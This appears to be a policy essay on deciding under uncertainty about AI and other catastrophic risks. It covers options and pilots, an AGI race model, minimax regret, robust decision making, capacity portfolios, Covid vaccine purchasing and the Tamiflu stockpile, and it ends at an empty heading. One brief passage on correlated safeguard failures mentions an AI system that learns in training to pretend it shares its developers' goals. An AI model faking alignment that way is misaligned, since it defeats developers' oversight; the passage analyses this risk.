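When a planner would learn too little by waiting, it can pay to try the measure on a small scale. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can install an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. Installing the system earns money at once, but the installed system captures only part of later improvements in AI. Waiting costs nothing, but the company learns nothing about its own operations. A pilot earns nothing directly, but it makes the company better at using AI by the time it decides again one period later.

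The pilot is better than waiting if

cost of the pilot ≤ expected increase in the value of the later decision

In one of Tewari's illustrations, AI quality is 1 today and averages 1.8 in the next period. If an installed system captures 20 percent of the improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014 and installing now is worth −0.098. If it captures 80 percent, installing now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Tewari chose these numbers to show how the model behaves, not to estimate real returns.

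Faster AI progress can therefore be a reason to commit later. If the next models will be much better and today's system will not benefit from them, a company gains more from learning how to use AI than from installing it now. The same reasoning applies to agencies that want to build large evaluation programmes quickly. An agency that runs a pilot on one fixed test may have nothing to reuse when newer models make the test obsolete. But if it learns how to get access to a model, judge unclear results and report them to someone who can act, it can use those skills on the next model too.

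Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI companies, but anyone can check the algebra. The bigger problem for planners is that the company in the model loses only some income by waiting. The model has no catastrophe, treats competition as a fixed cost, and assumes that everyone knows in advance how much they will learn from the pilot. For an agency facing a dangerous technology, fast progress makes equipment obsolete sooner but also brings the last safe date to commit closer.

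The capacity example gives a rough idea of what a pilot could be worth. Suppose a pilot prepared the planner to prevent 70 instead of 40 with a late purchase. At a 20 percent chance of severity, the value of waiting would rise from 3 to 9, so the pilot would be worth up to 6. Even if the pilot were free, waiting would gain only 9, compared with 15.6 for the option. A pilot is most useful when no supplier can offer an option, which is common for new kinds of expertise.

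### When rivals will not wait

A company or country may lose the value of waiting because a rival acts first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy AGI. Each can gain a prize V by deploying first. The system turns out safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. Deployment costs the leader I. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

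- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the prize is 60, deployment costs 10, each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the system has an even chance of being safe. The leader's expected payoff is −30 and the follower's is −50, so both countries want to lead. A country with no rival would not deploy, because not deploying would yield zero. If each country would instead lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the expected payoffs would be −480 and −500, so leading would still be better by 20. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which countries deploy despite an expected loss. This range is 20 to 120 when the catastrophe loss is 100, and 20 to 1,020 when it is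 1,000.

Good intentions can make this worse. If leaders trust their own country's system more than a rival's, those who most fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to race. Suppose each country thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. This belief raises the advantage of leading from 20 to 30 if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, and to 120 if it would mean a loss of 1,000.

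Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A regulator could make developers post a deposit and lose it if they deployed without a safety certificate. To make the leader as careful as someone who counted both countries' losses, the deposit would have to be twice the loss from the catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could pay this, but a smaller deposit would still help. The countries could also agree to share the prize. With the numbers above and a catastrophe loss of 100, the follower would need to receive about 45 percent of it. Reliable monitoring would help while both countries were far from AGI, because each could see that it had time for safety work. Near the end, it could instead lead a country that saw its rival about to win to rush out an unsafe system.

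The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one country holds back, the other deploys. If both held back, each would get zero, which is better than either −30 or −50. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, stable cooperation is possible when the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes countries before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. He compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting over time to later research. Tan's model is therefore good evidence that the prospect of a shared catastrophe does not automatically deter countries from deploying, but much weaker evidence that real governments cannot agree to wait.

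For those buying protection, the race between AI developers mainly affects the deadline. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not frighten developers into slowing down, because the prize for winning would be unchanged. Planners who think this even fairly likely should calculate their latest safe date for committing from the developers' fastest plausible schedule, and not count on a slowdown to give them more time.

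### Options in name only

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delaying to keep options open can gradually reduce the benefits of acting or miss an important window altogether. Delay helps only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later, or if the action itself will become more beneficial.

Many arrangements that people call options lack the features that make an option valuable. In 2004 the management scholars Adner and Levinthal warned that a series of decisions is not automatically a real option. As Tewari summarises their argument, the holder needs a credible right, a limit on possible losses, and a meaningful decision to make later.

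AI preparations can easily fail these tests. If a company promises an evaluator access "in an emergency" but can change its mind, the evaluator has no credible right. A pilot without a stopping rule can use up money for years, so its possible losses have no clear limit. If a ministry would keep a team of specialists whatever the evidence showed, the team is a commitment, and the ministry should judge it as one. Tewari recommends stating in advance which observation would turn a pilot into a full deployment and which would end it.

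An option that the supplier won't honour can be worse than no option. If the planner in the capacity example pays 2 for a right and the supplier then refuses to honour it, the planner still has to buy late. At a 20 percent chance of severity, the expected gain falls from 15.6 to 1, which is less than the 3 from waiting without an option.

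## Choosing when nobody can agree on the odds

In the capacity example, planners can agree to buy the option if they all put the probability of severe harm between 2.7 and 67 percent. But suppose a minister has three advisers who put the probability at 1, 20 and 80 percent, and nobody can show which of them is right. The adviser at 1 percent would wait, the one at 20 percent would buy the option, and the one at 80 percent would commit at once.

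The least controversial step is to drop any plan that is never better than some other plan and sometimes worse. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes this advice as close to universally accepted. It doesn't help the minister, because each of the three plans is best on somebody's estimate. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls choosing among the remaining plans the "fundamentally hard part" of deciding under uncertainty.

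Someone without probabilities to average over can choose the plan whose worst result is least bad, a rule economists call maximin. Another rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a plan falls short of the best plan in the same case.

### Regret in the capacity example

If the probability is 80 percent, committing gains 70 and waiting gains 12, so a minister who waited would have a regret of 58. The same subtraction gives the rest of the table.

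| Plan | Regret at 1% | Regret at 20% | Regret at 80% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 9.2 | 5.6 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Wait | 0 | 12.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Buy the option | 1.3 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A minister who follows minimax regret should buy the option, even if two more advisers joined, one certain that the risk is severe and one certain that it isn't. The largest regrets would then be 10 for committing, 75 for waiting and 4 for the option.

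The adviser at 20 percent does not affect this result. In this example a plan's regret is always largest at one end of the range of probabilities, so only the two extreme advisers matter. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) finds something similar in larger problems. When planners have to set two capacities, for instance, at most three scenarios determine the answer, however many the planners listed. The paper concludes that planners who use this method to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

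Maximin gives a different answer, which depends on what the minister counts. If the minister counts the damage that a plan fails to prevent, committing costs 10 in every case, the option costs up to 11.6 and waiting costs up to 68, so the minister should commit. If the minister counts only the gain over doing nothing, waiting has the best worst case, a gain of about 0.2, so the minister should wait. Regret is the same either way, because any cost that doesn't depend on the plan cancels out. Anderson and Zachary see this as a practical advantage, since an electricity planner who uses regret doesn't have to estimate the cost of a hydrogen network that somebody else might build.

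They also tried both rules on problems with two equally likely scenarios and three plans, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. Choosing the plan with the lowest worst-case cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising regret gave 0.329. The best possible rule when the scenarios are equally likely is to choose the plan with the lowest average cost. That gave 0.325, so minimising regret did almost as well in this simple test.

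### How an unused alternative changes the ranking

Now suppose a contractor offers the minister a larger programme. It costs 40 now and, if the risk is severe, prevents the loss of 100 and another 50 of damage elsewhere. Its expected gain is 150p − 40, or 80 at a probability of 80 percent. The regrets become:

| Plan | Regret at 1% | Regret at 20% | Regret at 80% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
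| Commit now | 9.2 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Wait | 0 | 12.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Buy the option | 1.3 | 0 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Larger programme | 38.7 | 25.6 | 0 | 38.7 |

The minister should now commit to the original capacity instead of buying the option. Nobody has learned anything new about the risk or about the first three plans, and nobody is going to build the larger programme. If the contractor withdraws the offer, the option becomes the best choice again.

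Decision theorists say that minimax regret violates the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the principle that adding a plan should change the choice only if the new plan is chosen. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player who minimises regret is indifferent among three moves, but prefers one of the remaining two when the third is removed.

Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for public contracts can exploit this. A firm that sells finished capacity could submit the larger programme, expecting to lose, so that the minister buys its smaller product instead of a rival's option. But a new plan can't change a minimax regret choice between the existing plans if, in every case, some existing plan is at least as good. (*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a version of this condition as one of the axioms for its own regret rule.)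 Planners therefore need to worry only about proposals that would be the best plan in at least one case, as the larger programme is at 80 percent, and they should find out whether those bidders could deliver.

### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Minimax regret ranks a fixed list of plans, but planners can also use disagreement about the future to improve the list. Researchers at RAND developed a method for this called *robust decision making*. It grew out of an argument there about computer simulations of combat. In 1982, while the British fleet was sailing to the Falklands, sceptics challenged the supporters of these models to predict the war. The supporters declined and said that the models were for insight rather than prediction. Robust decision making is partly an attempt to explain how a model that can't predict could still help someone decide. It has four main steps:

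1. The people involved agree on their goals, some candidate plans and the things they are unsure about, and analysts build a model that connects plans to results.
2. The analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain values.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each plan misses its goals.
4. They compare the plans' strengths and weaknesses, revise the plans to deal with those conditions, and run them again.

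The capacity example is small enough to do this by hand. The analysis starts with the plan to buy the option and treats q, the chance that the supplier honours it, as the uncertain value. If the probability of severe harm is 20 percent, buying the option has an expected gain of 1 + 14.6q, compared with 10 for committing. The option is therefore the worse plan whenever q is below about 62 percent.

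The planner could revise the plan by buying options from two suppliers. If each has a 60 percent chance of delivering and their failures are unrelated, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one will deliver. The two options together cost 4 and gain 11.3, compared with 9.8 for an option from only one such supplier. The revised plan is therefore better than committing. The next round of testing might include futures in which both suppliers depend on the same chip manufacturer and fail together. In those futures, the second option wastes 2, and the gain falls to 7.8. The planner could then look for a supplier with a different source of chips.

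An early study of climate policy applied the method on a larger scale, comparing a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. The researchers used a model with thirty uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures. All of these reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone was best where climate damage was small and few obstacles slowed the spread of new technology, and the combination was best otherwise. The researchers then had a computer search for futures that would contradict this conclusion, and it found none. People who disagreed about the climate could therefore see which assumptions favored the tax alone.

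Analysts who use the method often look for the plan that keeps regret below some limit in the most futures. This prevents one extreme future from determining the choice, as it can under minimax regret. But the count depends on which futures the analysts generate, so a plan that fails only in a rare catastrophe can still look robust. For AI risk, planners should examine the failures as well as count them.

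Public agencies have used the method for real decisions, mostly about water. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019) explain in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* why the method suits long-term water planning, where river flows seem to be departing from the historical record. In work for the US Bureau of Reclamation, the method helped the parties that share the Colorado River agree, despite competing interests, on where their supplies were vulnerable.

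### Planning the first step and preparing the next ones

A plan doesn't have to work in every future if its owners can change it in time. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for designing such plans. Planners define success and estimate when the current policy will stop achieving it in each of several scenarios. The authors call this the policy's "sell-by date". The planners then estimate sell-by dates for other possible actions and join the actions into sequences, or pathways, in which a new action starts when the previous one is no longer good enough.

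The result looks like a metro map. In one illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Switching to action B helps for only about five more years, and then the planners must switch again. Actions A and D last a century in every scenario, and action C does in all but one. The planners can then decide whether a cheaper action is worth the risk of having to switch. They choose a first step, the *signposts* (facts to monitor) and the triggers that will start each later action. They also do whatever is needed now to keep the later actions possible.

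Haasnoot and colleagues apply this to the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They define success as no floods, no harm to nature, and a water shortage no more than about once in ten years. They estimate that the current policy will work for about 30 years and that modest improvements will add about ten more. After that, the Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea, which would store more fresh water, or install large pumps to keep it at its present level. Choosing the pumps would rule out the plans for storing water that depend on a higher lake.

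An agency preparing for AI risks may find that tools it builds inside one company's systems work nowhere else. Training a small team on several companies' models would keep more options open.

The main difficulty in applying adaptive planning to AI is time. A Dutch planner who knows only that a sell-by date falls between 40 and 60 years from now still has decades to prepare. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates by more than a year within 2026. A signpost is useless if it appears after the latest safe date for the next step, so planners who expect little warning have to take that step before the signpost appears or secure the option to take it later.

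There is also little direct evidence that adaptive plans lead to better results than ordinary ones. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier RAND study's point that following one plan over time proves nothing about a planning method unless a competing plan runs alongside it. They simplified the IJsselmeer case in many ways and present it only as an illustration and a first test. However, planners have developed adaptive plans for the Thames Estuary, and the Dutch government's Delta Programme has adopted the same general approach.

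### What researchers have done for AI

So far researchers have mostly recommended these methods for AI policy rather than used them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the most direct case for robust decision making. AI companies' safety policies contain triggers for the companies' own decisions, such as withholding a model, but they contain little guidance on what governments, cloud providers and other companies should do if prevention fails. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though the players wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

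Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry of scenarios. Companies, agencies and infrastructure operators would file plans for each scenario, including what would make them act and what resources they would use. A reviewing body would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. People could do this without agreeing on how likely the scenarios are. But Mengesha does not model how policies would perform across different futures, and nobody has tried the registry. He also acknowledges that organisations might file plans they are unable or unwilling to carry out.

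Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts of AGI the way defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. They suggest concrete signs that planners should reconsider their assumptions, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. Their study reviews forecasting methods and makes recommendations, but it does not test a particular purchase or policy. (Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

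Both proposals need a good list of scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to produce one, based on a US programme that makes insurers estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and the insurers estimate property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers. The paper proposes that teams write equally detailed scenarios for AI disasters. Insurance underwriters, working separately from the writers, would then estimate each scenario's probability and cost, and the two groups would repeat the process.

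Their mathematical model starts from a standard insurance formula:

total loss by time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. An analyst who uses only past events leaves out every kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet, which for AI probably includes the worst ones. Each round of writing and pricing adds some of these to the estimate. The paper predicts that this will also reduce exaggerated fears, because describing every step of an implausible disaster gives underwriters good reasons to assign it a low probability.

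This is a proposal supported by a model rather than a trial. The terrorism programme is also a weaker precedent than it seems. Insurers answering the Atlanta question are told to assume the bomb has gone off, and they know which buildings and workers they cover nearby. They estimate only the damage, whereas underwriters of AI disasters would also have to estimate the probability, which is the part people disagree about most.

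A full robust decision making study of AI policy would have a similar problem with its model. The climate researchers could reject futures that did not reproduce fifty years of economic data, but nobody has a comparable record of how much a testing team or a reserve of chips reduces AI risk. The results would therefore depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions. Running a model many times does not correct its structure, and all 10 million of Jones's runs contained the mismatch between costs and benefits. A small study of one purchase, with a handful of uncertain values that people can check, would be a better place to start.

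### Whether a choice always implies odds

Many economists and statisticians think planners should state their probabilities even when the evidence is poor. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain reasonable conditions acts as if they had assigned probabilities to the possible outcomes and maximised expected utility, the average value of the results to them. On this view, a minister who buys the option is acting as if the probability of severe harm were between 2.7 and 67 percent. Stating that range would let other people challenge it. The minister could also give the three advisers equal weight, in which case the average would be about 34 percent and the minister would still buy the option.

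The larger programme adds to the case for this view. Once it is available, a minister who minimises regret commits to the original capacity, even though that plan is no longer the best one at any probability of the risk. Below about 61 percent, either waiting or the option gains more, and above that the larger programme does.

Defenders of minimax regret can reply that Savage's conditions are less compelling than they sound. Anderson and Zachary, who are critical of the rule, note that his original theorem needs an infinite set of scenarios. Many later versions require people to have preferences between lotteries, such as building a power station if a coin lands heads and a wind farm if it lands tails. The economist Jörg Stoye has also derived minimax regret from eight conditions, so it too has a logical foundation. Manski, who is sympathetic to the rule, concludes only that there is "no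 clearly best way" to choose among the plans that remain.

A more practical reply is that governments are made up of many people with different beliefs. If a ministry announces a probability of 20 percent, any losing bidder can claim that officials picked the number to favour somebody else. Anderson and Zachary think this is one reason public bodies like minimax regret, because a fixed procedure protects them from suspicions of favouritism. But the protection is limited if a bidder can change the result by submitting a plan that it expects to lose.

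Other methods fall between the two positions. Planners can agree on a range of probabilities, or only that one scenario is less likely than another, then judge each plan by the least favourable odds still allowed and choose the one that does best. This becomes ordinary expected-value reasoning if the range narrows to a single set of probabilities, and a pure worst-case rule, applied to either costs or regret, if planners allow every possible set.

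Even this requires a judgement about odds, because somebody has to decide where the range ends. With the larger programme on offer, the minister should commit if the most worried adviser's estimate is 80 percent, but buy the option if it is 75 percent. The minister should therefore publish the range with the decision and explain why the range ends where it does.

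## Buying broad or targeted capacity

Suppose that, for the same price, a planner can buy broad capacity, such as a general emergency team, and remove half of the harm from every threat, or buy targeted capacity and remove 90 percent of the harm from one. The targeted purchase is better when

0.9 × the named threat's share of the expected harm > 0.5

which means a share above 0.5/0.9, or about 56 percent. If engineered pathogens account for 40 percent of the total and cyberattacks for 35 percent, the broad purchase prevents 50 percent of all harm and the better targeted one prevents 36 percent. If pathogens account for 70 percent, the targeted purchase prevents 63 percent and wins.

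The relevant share is the share of expected harm that the purchase can reach. Suppose pathogens account for 70 percent of the expected harm, but only half of that would come from people who order DNA from a commercial supplier. A system that checks those orders reaches only 35 percent of the harm, so the broad purchase is better after all. People easily miss this because they argue about "biological risk" and then buy something much narrower.

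### Splitting the money

The planner can also buy some of each, which makes sense if the first part of a budget achieves more than the last. Suppose half the money buys three quarters of the effect. A half-size broad programme then removes 37.5 percent of all harm, and a half-size targeted programme removes 67.5 percent of the harm from the named threat. If each programme removes the same fraction of the remaining harm whether or not the other is running, together they remove about 80 percent of the harm from the named threat and 37.5 percent of the rest. This mix removes more expected harm than spending the whole budget on either programme when the named threat accounts for between 30 and 78 percent of the expected harm.

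Buying a mix is also safer when people can't agree on the share. If the expected harm is 100 and the share could be 20 or 80 percent, the largest regret is 32 for the targeted purchase, 22 for the broad one and about 4 for the mix.

These results depend on diminishing returns. If half the money bought only half the effect, the mix would never be the best choice. Some protections suit a mix even less, because half of one is nearly useless. If only half of the companies that make DNA to order check their customers, anyone they turn away can go to the other half.

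### Threats that arrive together

A response team that faces a cyberattack and an epidemic in the same week has to divide its staff. Suppose the team then removes only a quarter of the harm instead of half, and 40 percent of the expected harm comes from such double emergencies. The broad purchase then removes 40 percent of the harm overall, and the targeted purchase becomes the better choice at a share of 44 percent instead of 56.

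Emergencies can also make each other worse. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would cause 30 units of harm, an epidemic would also cause 30, and the two together would cause 100 because the hospitals couldn't treat the sick. If both would otherwise happen, a measure that stops 90 percent of such cyberattacks prevents 63 units on average, since it also prevents most of the extra 40. The broad purchase prevents 50. Planners should therefore include in a threat's share all the harm that would not happen without it, even though the shares may then add up to more than 100 percent.

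### Sorting AI purchases

| Purchase | Kind | What it helps against | When it achieves little |
|---|---|---|---|
| General incident response | Broad | Most AI emergencies that people notice in time | Nobody has the authority to act on a warning |
| Backup systems for essential services | Broad | Loss of power, water or payments, whatever the cause | The backup uses the same software or suppliers as the main system |
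| Screening of DNA synthesis | Targeted | People who order genetic material for a pathogen | Some suppliers don't screen |
| Repair of vulnerable software | Targeted | Cyberattacks by people or AI systems | Owners don't install the repairs |
| Tools to verify agreements on AI development | Targeted | Secret breaches of an agreement | There is no agreement |

Verification tools, such as devices that record how a developer uses its chips, are unusual because their value depends on a political agreement. They are almost useless without one, but governments may refuse to sign an agreement they cannot check. Paying to develop the tools early is therefore a bit like buying an option.

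Software repair is broader than it sounds, because criminals, hostile states and AI systems that attack computers on their own all use the same flaws. It also has the clearest published costs. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving other organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* puts Anthropic's contribution at up to $100 million in model usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to groups that support open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, about 150 more organisations then joined, including some in power, water and healthcare.

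Anthropic reports that finding flaws is no longer the slowest step, and that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch them. The donations to groups that help with this work amount to 4 percent of the maximum value of the credits, although the credits may also help people write repairs. Anyone with more to spend should probably pay for repairs before more searching. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) and a group of large companies announced Akrites, a shared response team with a single process for disclosing and fixing flaws. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, and its owner IBM announced what they describe as a $5 billion commitment that includes developing and releasing patches.

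Removing a whole class of flaws might be cheaper than repairing them one at a time. Bradley and Sastry, in *The Great Refactor*, propose that the US government spend $100 million to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030. The new code would be in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common errors in how programs use memory. The budget comes to $1 a line, which seems plausible only if AI does most of the rewriting.

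Founders Pledge, which advises donors, funded broad capacity with a $156,770 grant to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The grant pays for research on how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, but not for a response team, which would cost far more.

### The case for broad resilience

Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* compares AI safety to fire safety, where a building needs alarms, extinguishers and an escape plan as well as rules to prevent fires. It argues that most funders concentrate on preventing the release of dangerous AI, and that prevention will become harder as companies and countries race each other. Resilience would still help if prevention failed, and would also help against pandemics and nuclear war. People building it could start from existing crisis management methods.

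The best part of this argument is that a planner can buy resilience without knowing which threat will come. But some of the measures Founders Pledge lists target specific threats. A mechanism for shutting down a dangerous AI system, for example, does not protect against a person who makes a pathogen with the help of one that follows instructions. General disaster preparedness, also on the list, fits the argument much better.

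One objection to broad programmes is that they spread their money too thinly, so a team that prepares for everything may have nobody who can recognise an engineered virus or read a model's internal records. The other is that nobody knows how much harm the programmes prevent. The 50 percent in the rule is an assumption, and if the true figure is 20 percent, a targeted purchase is the better choice at a share of only 22 percent.

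Planners can measure some kinds of resilience. For example, they can disconnect a hospital's main computer system in a drill, time how long the staff take to resume treating patients, and repeat the drill with a different failure. They still would not know how the hospital would cope with a catastrophe unlike any of the drills. Targeted programmes usually have better numbers, but these can mislead too. A programme might find ten thousand flaws, of which attackers might have used only a handful.

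### What governments bought against Covid-19

Covid-19 vaccine purchases provide better evidence, because economists recommended a portfolio during the pandemic and could later compare it with what governments bought. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to produce 300 million doses and have the first ready by January 2021. Perna (2021), the general who ran its operations, told the Senate that it had sought a diverse portfolio across four vaccine technologies. BloombergQuint's *Operation Warp Speed Hedges Bets on Different Vaccine Platforms* reported deals for six candidates, with two more to follow. In January 2021 there were still six candidates, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the audit office of the US Congress.

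By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion and regulators had authorised two of the vaccines. Both used messenger RNA, a technology that regulators had never approved for people before the pandemic, so a buyer who backed only proven technologies would have funded neither.

In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) calculated how many vaccine candidates each country should fund and how much factory capacity it should build "at risk", meaning before trials showed whether the vaccines worked. For the United States, the best portfolio in their August 2020 model had 27 candidates and factories for 462 million courses a month. Expected usable capacity was only about 98 million courses a month, because most candidates would fail.

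This portfolio cost $170 per American and produced an expected benefit of $923. Half the budget would have funded 18 candidates, for an expected benefit of $775. The first half of the money returned about $9 per dollar, and the second half about $1.75. The second half was still worth spending, but a planner facing other threats might have found a better use for it.

Governments built much less capacity than Ahuja and colleagues had recommended. The researchers estimate that the United States had at-risk capacity for 0.45 billion courses of the vaccines that succeeded, compared with a recommended 1.05 billion. With the larger amount, the country would have finished vaccinating in March 2021 instead of July, a gain of $167 billion. For the world, the estimated gain was $1.14 trillion. The researchers are evaluating their own advice, but the estimated gains are so much larger than the likely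 costs that the extra capacity would have been worth buying even if the estimates were considerably off.

Companies had little reason to build that much on their own. Capacity for another billion vaccine courses a year would have been worth about $1.75 trillion to society but would have earned manufacturers only about $30 billion in revenue. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) therefore argue for public support in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*. The effect of that support depends largely on the form of the contract.

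In hindsight, the amount of capacity mattered more than the variety of candidates. By January 2021 only one vaccine with substantial investment had definitely failed, the University of Queensland's, for which Australia had signed a $1 billion contract. So many others had succeeded that Ahuja and colleagues concede diversification had "so far not been critical". They don't know whether the world was lucky or they had been too pessimistic. Either way, buyers in summer 2020 could not have counted on so many successes.

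Variety also didn't prevent shortages that affected every manufacturer. One factory told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that suppliers used to ship within a week. Trained staff were so scarce that officials asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people to check quality at two factories. By the end of January, the companies had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March. An agency that funds five teams to test AI models could have the same trouble if all five need the same few experts.

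### Candidates that fail for the same reason

Backing several candidates helps less when one problem can defeat them all. In the model that Ahuja and colleagues used, a vaccine succeeds only if four things go right:

1. a vaccine against the virus is possible at all (90 percent likely);
2. the general technology works (80 percent for the established ones, 60 percent for messenger RNA);
3. the particular version of that technology works (80 percent);
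4. the candidate itself works and its maker can produce enough of it (50 percent for one in final-stage trials).

A late-stage candidate using an established technology therefore has a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 chance of success, or about 29 percent. A second candidate of exactly the same type protects the buyer only against the fourth kind of failure. The model's inputs give the following chances that at least one candidate succeeds:

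| Candidates chosen | One | Two | Four | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the same version | 29% | 43% | 54% | 58% |
| Each from a different technology | 29% | 48% | 71% | 90% |
| No shared causes of failure | 29% | 49% | 74% | 100% |

Going from two vaccine candidates to four raises the chance of getting a working vaccine by about 11 percentage points if all are the same version, and by twice that if they use different technologies. Adding more candidates cannot raise the chance above 90 percent, because there is a 10 percent chance that no vaccine is possible. A buyer who wants protection in that case has to buy something else, such as treatments or better masks.

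Ahuja and colleagues also ran the model with more shared failure, and the best number of candidates for the United States rose from 27 to 30. They doubled the chance that a version of a technology fails and halved the chance that each candidate fails, intending to keep the overall odds the same. But this raises a late-stage candidate's combined chance of passing the last two steps from 40 to 45 percent, and the increase is much larger for early-stage candidates. The rise from 27 to 30 therefore mixes the effect of shared causes with the effect of better odds.

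Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, has a similar problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are unrelated, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, so nine of the safeguards add no protection.

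Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques to see which conditions would make each one fail. The three that fit most easily into current training are learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. They share nearly all their weaknesses. For instance, all three could fail if a system learned early in training to pretend it shared its developers' goals. A better pair might be debate, in which AI systems expose each other's errors before a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Each covers most of the other's weaknesses, but both could still fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and it consists of reasoned judgements rather than tests.

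A less reliable technique can therefore be the better purchase for a funder. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, leaves a 5 percent chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, leaves a 2 percent chance.

### A stockpile of doubtful use

Britain's stock of influenza drugs is a targeted purchase whose value experts still dispute. According to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), the health department spent £424 million on nearly 40 million units of Tamiflu between 2006 and 2013. Patients used 2.4 million units in the last four of those years. The government wrote off 10 million units, 6.5 million of them because the health service had kept poor records of how it stored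 them.

A sound purchase can still see little use, since severe pandemics are rare and drugs expire. The more serious doubt was whether Tamiflu saved lives. Experts broadly agreed that it shortened symptoms, but a government review found no published evidence that such drugs reduced deaths. Official advisers nevertheless recommended assuming that they would cut hospital admissions and deaths by 40 to 50 percent. The department used this assumption to justify the stockpile. In its worst-case scenario, the whole package of pandemic measures had a net benefit of about £32 billion a year.

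The auditors thought stockpiling was probably justified even on more cautious assumptions, because a severe pandemic would do so much damage. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was less satisfied. Its *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014) criticised manufacturers for withholding trial results. The committee said the case for stockpiling rested on "judgement rather than on evidence" and asked the government to reconsider spending another £49 million, according to Chemistry World's *UK committee asks government to think again on Tamiflu*.

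Later trials have strengthened the doubts about oseltamivir (Tamiflu). *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) combined 15 trials with 6,166 patients and found no clear reduction in hospital admissions. In a trial of 442 critically ill patients, those who received the drug died more often within 90 days than those who received no antiviral, according to UMC Utrecht's *REMAP-CAP finds oseltamivir ineffective in critically ill patients with influenza*. The researchers posted the full results in July 2026, and REMAP-CAP notes that these have not yet been peer reviewed.

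The question is still open. Sandercock (2026) wrote in *RECOVERY trial DMC report* that the committee monitoring another large trial had reviewed the new data and saw no reason to change that trial. JUCM reported on a study of 11,073 patients in Canadian hospitals, in which 3.5 percent of those who received the drug early died, compared with 4.9 percent of those who did not. Doctors chose whom to treat, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

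The department spent £136 million on a similar drug, Relenza, in case a new strain of influenza resisted Tamiflu. This was sensible, but it would help much less if drugs of this type do not prevent deaths. Independent trials of whether they do would have been useful alongside the second drug, and the auditors recommended more research of this kind.

### Where the vaccine comparison fails

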